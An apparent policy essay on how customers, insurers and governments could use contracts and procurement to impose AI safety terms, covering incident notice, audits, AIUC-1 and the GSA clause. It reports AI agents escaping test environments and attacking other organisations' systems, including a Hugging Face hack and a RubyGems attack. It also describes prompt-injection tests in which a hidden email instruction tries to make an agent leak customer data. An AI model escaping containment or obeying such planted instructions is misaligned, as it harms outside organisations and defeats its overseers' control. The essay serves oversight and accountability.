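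The recommendations would also apply to models that customers never see. Independent testing would cover every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

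None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and Anthropic has welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation.

### Models that nobody can buy

The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 involved an OpenAI research model that was not on sale, so a customer could have tested every product OpenAI sold that month without finding the problem. The incident wasn't unique. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

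Customers can't rely on mandatory incident reports to learn about loss-of-control incidents. Jefferson Public Radio notes that SB 53 sets a high threshold for what developers must report. Even if legislators widen the law to cover these incidents, as Newsom wants, developers will report to the state, which may not pass everything on to customers.

Buyers could ask developers about unreleased models directly, but they would need someone else to confirm most of the answers.

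| Question for the developer | Useful evidence | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model left its test environment in the past year? | Incident records | An auditor with access to the original system logs, or the organisations affected |
| Can models reach the internet during tests? | Network settings and an attempt to get out | An auditor on site, preferably unannounced |
| Which tests must a model pass before staff can use it? | The written rule and dated results | An auditor who compares those dates with the dates when staff got access |
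| How quickly could the developer shut a model down? | A timed drill | An auditor who watches the drill |
| How much computing power goes into automating AI research? | Usage records | An auditor; a cloud provider may know only the total |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and what was off limits? | The auditor's contract and full report | The buyer |

An auditor can check that a record is accurate more easily than they can check that it is complete. If a developer has 20 unreleased models and shows the auditor only 18, the auditor could describe all 18 correctly and still miss a dangerous one. Computing records might reveal the gap. Suppose the developer used 100 million chip-hours in a year, but the projects it listed account for only 80 million. The auditor could ask what the other 20 million were for. A small project might still escape notice, so auditors would also need employees to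 tell them what was missing. The November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may be freer to speak.

Developers have good reasons not to give every customer these details, because they could help a competitor or an attacker. An auditor can examine them in confidence and tell customers only whether the developer met the standard and which parts the auditor couldn't check. Customers then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, so it matters who chose and paid the auditor.

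Audits of unreleased models also go out of date quickly. An auditor who visits in March can't vouch for a model that the developer starts training in June, and the developer might replace its models several times during a customer's three-year contract. The customer would need regular audits throughout the contract and prompt notice of any serious incident between audits.

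## Can corporate customers impose safety terms on AI developers?

AI developers now promise their corporate customers that they will cover copyright claims and won't train on customer data without permission. No corporate customer seems to have announced winning a promise about how a developer contains its unreleased models. The largest buyers spend enough to ask for one. But developers write the standard contracts, and many customers access a model only through another software company, which may have no right to the information they want.

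### From questionnaire to renewal

A hospital that wants AI to summarise patient notes first has to work out what it is buying. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* advises buyers to find out whether the seller trains its own models, adapts someone else's or only resells access. Buyers should also consider what the AI will do, since an agent that approves invoices can do more damage than a tool that summarises them.

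The buyer then sends a questionnaire. Sellers often got a different one from each customer, so in October 2025 the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a shared set of questions. A vendor quoted by Business Wire welcomed it as a replacement for "scattered, repetitive, or irrelevant questions".

Buyers can then ask for evidence. TechTarget's list includes test summaries, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a service company's controls. Since June 2026, buyers have also been able to ask whether the developer takes part in a voluntary federal scheme, under which the government tests models for hacking ability and can get up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners do. The test that decides which models the scheme covers is classified, so buyers may learn little more than whether the developer took part.

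In negotiation, the customer tries to turn the seller's questionnaire answers into binding terms. A seller that writes "we test every new model" may owe the customer nothing if it stops testing, unless the contract includes that promise. Once the contract starts, the customer has to watch for incidents and for updates that replace the model it tested. It can ask for the right to stay on the tested version.

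A customer's threat to leave is most believable as its contract nears renewal. Under OpenAI's May 2025 standard agreement, a customer must give at least 30 days' notice that it won't renew, and it may lose discounts if it reduces its order. A hospital that received a worrying audit report a week before renewal would be too late to give notice.

### What the standard contracts promise

The table compares contract terms that customers could use to make safety demands with the main text of OpenAI's agreement as of May 2025 and of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

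| Term | What a customer might ask for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test results | A report on how the developer tests and contains its models | A security audit report, at most once a year | No promise |
| Incident notice | A warning within three days if a model escapes | No promise | No promise |
| Access to evidence | Logs of what the model did | No promise | No promise |
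| Audit rights | A visit by the customer's auditor | No promise | No promise |
| Right to suspend use | A pause in use and payment until the developer fixes the problem | Any minimum commitment remains due | No pause, but the customer can leave at any time |
| Liability | Compensation for harm the model causes | Usually capped at 12 months' fees | Usually capped at 12 months' fees |

The liability cap can leave a customer with most of a large loss. According to Reworked, the typical cap across the big providers is 12 months' fees. Suppose a bank pays a developer $2 million a year, and the developer's AI agent sends $50 million to the wrong accounts. Even if the bank proved the developer was at fault, it could normally recover no more than $2 million, or 4% of the loss. OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Reworked reports that Microsoft and Google also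 disclaim the accuracy of their AI's output.

The bank might struggle to prove fault at all, because OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) warns that an unnamed major provider has added the words "solely responsible" to its updated terms. OpenAI (2023) already had the phrase in its business terms that August, and Oracle uses it for the AI functions in its software. Anthropic's terms don't use the phrase, but they supply the service "as is" and leave the customer to decide whether a person should review an output before anyone relies on it.

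Sellers have an argument for these clauses. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites, tells customers that they bear the cost of its AI's mistakes because their own settings determine what the AI is allowed to do. That is reasonable when a customer gives an agent far more access than it needs, but much less so when the fault lies in the model, which the customer can't inspect.

### A bank asks for incident notice

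The bank in the earlier example uses a flow-down clause to get incident notices from a model developer through a software firm. Suppose the bank wants to know within three days if any of the developer's models breaks into a computer system. If everything works, the developer discovers the break-in and tells the firm, which tells the bank.

The developer may refuse. The software firm must then either reject the bank's clause or make a promise it can't keep. If it makes the promise and the developer stays silent, the bank can hold only the firm responsible.

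Meanwhile, the developer's terms often reach the bank. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) applies the terms of Anthropic and other developers to DataRobot's customers as though they had bought from the developers directly. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which the customer agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms by signing. A bank with such a contract takes on duties to the developer but may not get a warning in return.

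If the developer agrees, the parties still have to define what counts as an incident. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when an agent misbehaves without an attacker, it is unclear whether this is a security incident, a product defect or a limitation of the technology. A clause that covers only unauthorised access to the bank's own data would not have applied to the Hugging Face hack.

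Confidentiality terms can also keep a company from telling its own customers about an AI incident. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer may share Anthropic's confidential information only with its own employees, agents and advisers. If Anthropic told a software firm about an incident in confidence, the firm would need permission to tell a bank that uses its software.

Notification delays also add up along the chain. If the developer has three days to tell the firm and the firm has three days to tell the bank, the bank may not hear until the sixth day. The developer's three days normally start only when it discovers the incident. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to pause new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI was investigating.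 If OpenAI didn't know in May, it could not have given notice then, whatever its contracts required.

A developer could avoid several of these problems by sending the same notice to every business customer and letting them pass it on. This would take little more effort than notifying one customer, but the software firm in this example probably can't make the developer do it.

### Who has the bargaining power?

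Anthropic's five largest customers, which spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, can expect its lawyers to read the contract changes they propose. A software firm spending $200,000 a year will probably have to accept the standard terms. Kim (2026) expects terms of service drafted by the companies alone to be the most common way of regulating AI for now. Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* reviewed contracts for several agent platforms and found that most had only standard disclaimers and few dealt with the particular risks of agents.

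A customer's power also depends on the contract it has already signed. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a company that commits to spend $12 million over a year and leaves after spending $4 million still owes the other $8 million. It can avoid this if OpenAI seriously breaches the agreement and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days, but a model's escape from a test environment is unlikely to count as a breach unless the contract covers containment. Anthropic's standard terms let a customer leave at any time, though it would still have to rebuild its software around another model.

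Developers impose safety terms on their customers. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) describes a usage policy that Anthropic brought into force on 12 November. The policy requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people and has rules on surveillance and weapons. It applies even to organisations that get Claude through a cloud provider or reseller. Anthropic can enforce its conditions all the way down a long supply chain because it can cut off anyone who ignores them. Few customers could put comparable pressure on Anthropic.

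Banks and insurers have some help from their regulators. In October 2025, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance requiring the firms it supervises to address AI in their vendor contracts and specify audit rights, Mayer Brown reports. A bank can therefore tell a developer that competing banks need the same term. The developer can't avoid the term by selling to a less demanding bank, and the bank worries less that insisting on it will be a competitive disadvantage.

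### The proposal for common terms

In October 2026, an opinion article in the Observer urged the largest banks, health systems and retailers to agree on minimum requirements for AI suppliers, within the limits of antitrust law, and write them into their next contracts. Suppliers would have to provide independent test results, give customers access to evidence after an incident, and fix controls that fail. Customers could suspend use in the meantime. Smaller companies would also benefit, because suppliers would build products to meet the large buyers' terms.

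The article also calls for a shared, anonymous record of AI incidents. It would be modelled on ORX, an association through which financial firms have pooled data on operational losses since 2002. The ORX banking database holds more than a million events, from fraud to system failures. An AI version would help a bank that has had a strange incident find out whether 50 others have had the same one. But the article acknowledges that companies have reasons to hide their failures.

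The proposed test results would cover the customer's intended use of the product. A hospital would learn how well an agent handles medical records, but not necessarily how the developer contains unreleased models. Buyers who wanted to know that would have to add it to their requirements.

According to the article, a possible start is PACT AI, the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI, which launched in summer 2026. Its members include Denver Health, Mount Sinai Health System and the National Retail Federation, a trade association. The coalition aims to develop and promote policy, make AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems) more professional, and expand the market for it.

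The coalition's members have so far promised to cooperate but haven't publicly committed to buying on common terms. Denver Health (2026) wants to develop shared ways of evaluating AI so that each health system doesn't have to invent its own. NRF (2026), the retail federation, wants its members to have a say in standards and policy, and describes the coalition's work as only beginning. Neither announcement includes a commitment to refuse AI products that fail a test. Lawfare mentions a 90-day formation process, so it would be early to expect results.

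PACT AI's members may also have conflicting interests. Modulos (2026) and SolasAI, both founding members, sell software for managing AI risk, so they gain if more companies pay for assurance, whether or not anyone rejects a product because of it. MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards* lists a larger market for AI verification among the coalition's initial priorities.

An earlier group, the Coalition for Health AI, had trouble putting similar plans into practice. In late 2023, it proposed a national network of laboratories to check medical AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the coalition quietly dropped the idea, and its leader now calls it a mistake.

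### How insurers spread multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurers have already made companies adopt one safety measure, multi-factor authentication, by requiring it for cover and renewal, according to the Observer article. Users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in.

An insurer gains directly from such a rule. Suppose a company has a 4% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $5 million, and multi-factor authentication cuts the chance to 1%. The insurer's expected annual payout falls from $200,000 to $50,000. If the system costs $40,000 a year, the insurer can offer a $100,000 annual discount for installing it and still gain $50,000, while the company gains $60,000.

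An insurer can enforce a requirement by refusing to pay a company that lied about meeting it. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication in its insurance application, and the company agreed to the cancellation.

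AI insurers have less data to work with. Kevin Schawinski, who runs Modulos, says they need to know how often a system fails and what each failure costs. Agents that companies have only just started using have little track record, and a new model can make even that out of date. A fault in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could spread this risk with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens.

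### What AIUC-1 tests

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents mentioned earlier, to try to give insurers something to measure. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular steps to get certified.

The AIUC-1 standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An outside firm audits the company's documents and controls each year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter. For example, testers might hide an instruction in an email to see whether the agent obeys it and sends customer data to a stranger. LRQA, a firm that offers related assessments, says an agent faces thousands of simulated attacks each quarter.

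Companies with certified agents include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. LRQA also names UiPath and Intercom as early adopters. Certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, ElevenLabs said that its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to cover risks specific to AI for the first time. The report doesn't name them, so it is hard to tell how many insurers rely on the standard, or whether any has refused cover to a company without it.

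Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. It also approves the auditors, and the company seeking a certificate chooses among them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money when an agent it has insured causes damage. That should make AIUC careful about losses its policies cover, but it has no such reason to worry about harm that nobody can claim for.

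A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent" and the seller decides which of its agents to submit. A certificate for a customer-service agent doesn't show how a developer contains an unreleased model. The controls on safety and society come closest to protecting outsiders, but Zeltser warns that a company can meet some of them with documents alone.

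### Would customers pay to protect outsiders?

The terms customers have obtained mostly protect the customers themselves. A bank whose chatbot copies a novelist's work could face a lawsuit, so OpenAI covers its enterprise customers against claims over output. A bank doesn't want its records to appear in answers to other users, so developers restrict training on them. Even AIUC-1 concentrates on the safeguards that matter most to enterprise buyers, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A buyer may have no financial reason to pay for a repair that protects only strangers, as in the earlier example of the poorly sealed test environment.

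Companies' response to the Hugging Face hack fits this objection. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that companies limited what their own agents could do and which systems those agents could reach. It mentions no company that suspended business with a developer or demanded better containment in the developer's laboratory. Some of this caution had other causes, since a survey earlier in the year had already found that only 12% of large companies were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

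Some customers may have negotiated further safety terms in private. OpenAI's standard agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission. A bank that had won a containment clause might not be free to disclose it, and its competitors then couldn't cite it when asking for the same terms.

The objection is weaker for incident notice and containment than for most other safety demands. If a bank learns that a model has started using stolen credentials to finish difficult tasks, it can search its logs for the same behaviour and restrict its agents. The bank asks for the warning to protect itself, but requiring the developer to look for incidents and report them also makes other companies safer.

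Better containment can also protect customers, because an escaped model might attack one of them. In the earlier example, a $5 million repair would prevent an expected $20 million a year of damage to strangers. If a tenth of that damage fell instead on the developer's 1,000 corporate customers, they would lose $2 million a year, or $2,000 each. Splitting the cost of the repair would take $5,000 from each customer, which they would recover in two and a half years. No customer would pay the $5 million alone, but if they all demanded the same contract term, they could make the developer pay for the repair to keep their business.

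Customers gain much less from other safety measures. A bank is hardly more likely than anyone else to suffer from a biological weapon, and it would probably prefer a powerful new model this year to a safer one next year. Contract terms are therefore more likely to secure incident reports than to delay a dangerous model.

The law could give customers more reason to care about harm to third parties. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in PYMNTS that a contract can settle which company bears a loss but doesn't bind regulators or the public. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that build or use AI from arguing in court that the AI itself caused the harm. If a bank's AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the bank may have to compensate the victim and be able to recover no more than a year's fees from the developer.

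In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would go further. Dickinson Wright explains that companies that build agents and businesses that run them could both face civil and criminal liability if the agents hacked someone. A bank's lawyers would have good reason to ask how the developer had tested the agent for such behaviour. They would have less reason to ask about a model that only the developer's staff use, because the bank wouldn't be liable for that model's actions.

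## What can governments require as customers?

Governments can make safety rules a condition of selling to them, and flow-down clauses can extend those rules to companies that never sign a government contract. In 2026 the US government wrote new conditions for AI suppliers, and California began writing its own. Most of these conditions protect the government's own data or concern a model's outputs to users. None seems to require a developer to contain its unreleased models.

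### Three routes to a requirement

In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) describes three ways the US government can turn a preference into a requirement. Congress can pass a law about what agencies buy. The president can issue an order, which officials then translate into standard contract terms. Or one agency can add a condition to one contract, with no new law or regulation. Outsiders may never notice such a condition, because they would have to find it among thousands of tenders and contracts.

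A condition can be a floor, which every bidder must meet, or a discriminator, which improves a bidder's score. Suppose Developer A's bid to supply a cybersecurity assistant scores 84 points and Developer B's scores 81. If the agency adds 5 points for letting the government test models before release, and only B allows this, B wins 86 to 84. If the agency makes testing a floor instead, it rejects A however good its product is. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone announces a mandate. By the time an agency turns it into a floor, most bidders may already comply.

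Government buyers are likely to rely heavily on such tests, because few agencies can evaluate an advanced model themselves and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major cyber incident. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, agreed to support evaluations for USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools.

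Some federal contract clauses also apply to a contractor's suppliers, which can include the developer of the model inside its product. Even without such a clause, a contractor that certifies compliance has good reason to get the same promise from its suppliers. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties.

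The bank in the earlier example couldn't make a developer promise to report incidents, because the developer could refuse the software firm's request. But a developer that refuses a federal condition risks losing every contractor that needs its model for government work. Contractors may also ask for more than the government does. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, some prime contractors wrote their own forms for suppliers to certify that they didn't use Claude, according to Mondaq's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live*. A subcontractor could receive a form that didn't match the government's demand.

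### Earlier rules that spread through purchasing

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, such as websites that work with a blind person's screen reader. Congress added the section in 1986, but it was weak until Congress strengthened it in 1998, and detailed standards became enforceable in June 2001. Companies that wanted federal business had to document how accessible their products were. Other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Tillipman writes that vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions.

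Some AI safety measures would be even harder to reserve for one customer. A developer can give the government its own version of a chatbot, but it is very unlikely to build a well-sealed test environment and use it only for models it plans to sell to agencies. A federal requirement to contain models during testing could therefore protect many people who never use the government's model.

FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began with guidance from the White House budget office in December 2011. A cloud company goes through a security review, and agencies can reuse the result instead of repeating the review. In practice, companies had to go through the programme to sell cloud services to the government long before Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

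Defence contractors resisted the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) more strongly. It checks how well they protect sensitive government information and grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling such information. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020, with five levels and outside assessments for nearly all its contractors. After complaints about the cost, especially for small firms, it cut the levels to three in 2021 and let many companies assess themselves. The requirement began appearing in contracts only in November 2025. Tillipman notes that contractors lobby, file comments and sue over rules like this, but rarely stop selling to the government.

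An AI rule that took as long as CMMC could arrive several model generations too late. Agencies can move faster by writing contract terms before completing a formal regulation, as they did with AI in 2026.

### The voluntary tests of frontier models

The voluntary federal testing scheme set up by executive order in June 2026 could develop as FedRAMP did. The order expressly doesn't authorise a licensing system for new models. But agencies don't need licensing powers to prefer suppliers that take part, and the largest developers already sell to the government. OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply.

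Industry had already weakened the scheme. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. A draft would have given the government access to a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners, but the version Trump signed 12 days later cut the maximum to 30 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. Tillipman objects that this secret threshold could determine who can sell advanced AI to the government. A losing bidder could challenge an agency's published criteria, but probably not the test behind them. CAISI's existing testing had been more open. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order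 into effect.

Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and approve outside assessors, while the NSA supplies classified details of threats in a confidential annex. The plan wouldn't require publishing the test questions, which developers could use to prepare their models.

The scheme would also need to define a clear safety threshold before buyers could use it to enforce one. A "covered" label means that a model has crossed a threshold of hacking ability and needs special handling, not that it has been judged safe. If an agency gives credit just for taking part, a developer could earn it with a model that shows dangerous hacking ability in the tests.

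### Rules about political neutrality

The White House budget office turned Trump's 2025 order on ideological neutrality into purchasing rules that December. Its memo sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and flag uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

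The documents agencies must collect from vendors to check this include the acceptable use policy, user instructions, and a model card or similar document summarising the model's training, known risks and test scores, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Vendors must also provide a way to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may ask about safety filters and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Agencies can therefore get some safety information through a rule about political bias, though vendors' answers on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet suggest that it may not be very detailed.

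The Energy Department gave these neutrality principles much stronger backing than a request for documents. Its 2026 policy treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, which matters because the False Claims Act covers only falsehoods that are material to the government's decision to pay. The department can end a contract over a breach, and the clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. An agency could use the same terms to enforce a safety rule on containment or incident reporting.

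### What the federal AI clause requires

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, published the first draft of a broader AI clause in March 2026. It issued the final wording on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. GSA used a "class deviation", which lets it change its contract terms before formal rulemaking. The rulemaking, including another round of public comments, is still to come.

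Suppliers won many changes to GSA's AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June version (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The table compares the March text in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) with the later versions, drawing on Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

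| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases it covers | All contracts for AI capabilities | Those where a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | Those where the model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use American systems as far as possible | Contractors must use American systems as far as possible |
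| Neutrality | Commercial efforts to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | A duty to follow them | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting a firm that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contract's model that may affect government data |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
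| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final clause still gives agencies much more than corporate customers get from OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts. A supplier must report serious incidents, give officials a way to oversee and interrupt the model, and provide a summary of the steps the model recorded, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The clause overrides any conflicting terms in the supplier's own contract.

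Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can also run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. A supplier must tell the agency within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. If a developer made its model more willing to answer questions about growing dangerous viruses, for instance, the agency could stop using it. But the clause doesn't forbid the change or require the developer to warn anyone else.

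These terms cover the model the government is buying. The final clause would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, because the hack involved a research model that wasn't on sale. The government could suspend its use of ChatGPT after such an incident, but it would have to learn about the incident some other way.

Even for models on sale, the clause's requirements may not pass from the contractor to the developer. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that runs its model for a contractor will usually receive that data. But if the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may never receive any, in which case the contractor doesn't have to pass the requirements on to it. The contractor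 must still meet the clause even though it didn't train the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors may have to depend on model providers for the information they need.

### California's order on AI suppliers

Governor Newsom described public purchasing as "one of the most powerful tools" for shaping company behaviour in an order he signed on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) told two departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Companies would have to "attest to and explain" their safeguards against harmful bias, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including those involving free speech,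 voting and unlawful surveillance.

The departments had 120 days to make their recommendations, until 28 July, according to Baker Botts' *California Publishes Executive Order on AI* (2026). California doesn't seem to have issued the certifications themselves by early December. Newsom's September order on AI safety lists N-5-26 among the state's achievements but mentions no certifications. The March order also doesn't tell agencies to reopen existing contracts, as Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes, so even a finished certification might affect suppliers only gradually.

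An attestation is also weaker than an audit, because a developer could accurately describe its surveillance policy and still fail to follow it. The three areas cover how people use AI and what it produces, but not how developers test and contain their models. Newsom's administration is looking to legislation to address those risks instead. The November recommendations would apply to AI companies whether or not they sell to the state. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

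N-5-26 also called for recommendations on suspending contractors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would let the state penalize contractors without running its own investigation. But it probably wouldn't cover a ruling against OpenAI in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, since that case is about public nuisance and business practices.

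Suppliers worried that they might not be able to satisfy both California and the federal government. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) warned in April that measures to reduce harmful bias might look to federal officials like the ideological bias they had banned. The conflict is now less serious for GSA contracts because the final clause dropped most of the wording about ideology. It could still arise at the Energy Department, or at any other agency that uses the original principles.

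N-5-26 also requires California's chief information security officer to review new federal supply chain risk designations. If the officer finds one improper, state agencies can keep buying from the company. The order came a few weeks after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. When two governments disagree about a supplier, each one's threat to stop buying puts less pressure on the company, because it can keep selling to the other. This protects companies that a government has punished unfairly, but it could equally help those that deserved it.

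### Buying Claude at half price

On 29 June, a month before the certification advice was due, California announced an agreement to buy Claude (Maxwell, 2026, *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*). State agencies, cities and counties get a 50% discount, and Anthropic provides free training and technical help. According to EIN Presswire's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*, the motor vehicles department is using Claude to cut waiting times, and the emergency services office uses it to find and fix weaknesses in state software.

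The announced terms include nothing about how Anthropic tests or contains its models. California's technology director talked about using the state's purchasing power to buy tools quickly and "for the best price". The state does check how its own departments will use AI. Under the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, a department completes a risk assessment form for each planned use before buying. It keeps the form on file if the risk is low and submits it for review if the risk is moderate or high. Cities and counties are only encouraged to do the same.

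The US government has also bargained hard over price. Federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until 31 October and now get 40% off usage, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). OpenAI offers them 50% off usage, and Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini.

Low prices can weaken a government's threat to leave. Suppose Anthropic would charge $100 million for a year's use at full price and its costs are half of that, in line with the 50% margin it expected in 2025. If a government paying full price left, Anthropic would lose $50 million in profit. With a 40% discount, the government would pay $60 million and Anthropic would lose only $10 million in profit. With California's 50% discount, it would lose nothing.

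Actual margins may differ, and developers presumably offer these discounts because they expect to gain in other ways. Officials who get used to Claude may pay more for it later, and other customers may trust a company more if the government uses its products. In the earlier comparison of M + D with C, a government that buys at a deep discount has little M to withhold, so its influence depends mostly on D. It could also ask for a smaller discount and an audit.

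### How cities buy AI

City governments have less bargaining power. The most detailed account is *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven American cities. The interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, before the current federal rules. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves.

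When a city buys something expensive, it normally publishes its requirements, scores the competing proposals and negotiates a contract. Officials can ask about safety at each stage. But cities acquire many AI tools without going through these stages, because staff can buy cheap tools with a government card and use free ones without buying anything. One IT director said that nobody had much oversight of purchases below a certain five-figure sum, or even knew about them. Another official's city had run a generative AI trial that cost $5.

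Cities set these spending limits on the assumption that cheap purchases carry little risk, which is less true of AI than of office chairs. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. Companies can also donate products, as Palantir did with its predictive policing software in New Orleans.

Cities also "piggyback" on contracts that another government has negotiated, often without adding their own terms. When they buy cheap tools, they accept the vendor's terms of use. Even in a full purchasing process, they had to sign a contract before they could try paywalled software, and three city employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. One city found that its contract entitled it to only five phone calls for support.

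Johnson and colleagues found that governments often lacked leverage over vendors. A city that spent $100,000 a year on Claude would provide less than 0.001% of Anthropic's revenue. Some officials also didn't know what to ask for. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor whether it might give residents wrong information.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which could cover free and cheap tools as well as expensive ones. Many of the employees interviewed had also adopted language from the GovAI Coalition's model contract, which requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and let the city monitor and audit the system. Most cities used only the parts that mattered most to them. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leaned towards large cities. Small towns probably have even less influence over vendors.

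Local governments have bought a lot more AI since then. The Federation of American Scientists found over 1,000 state and local AI contracts in California, Utah and Florida alone. It warns that shared contracts can lock many governments into the same terms. Shared contracts could also spread good terms. If California had negotiated audit rights into its Claude agreement, every city that bought through it might have got them without bargaining.

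### Europe and Canada

European public bodies can use the EU's model contract clauses when they buy AI. The clauses grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. They first appeared in 2023 and were updated in March 2025 to match the AI Act. A full set covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who qualifies for welfare benefits, and a lighter set covers the rest. The full set requires the supplier to manage the system's risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and accept audits.

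The clauses remain advisory, as longform.social notes, so a public body can leave out any that a supplier dislikes. They are probably most useful to small towns that can't afford lawyers to write their own. Like the GSA clause, they cover the system the public body is buying, not the developer's other models.

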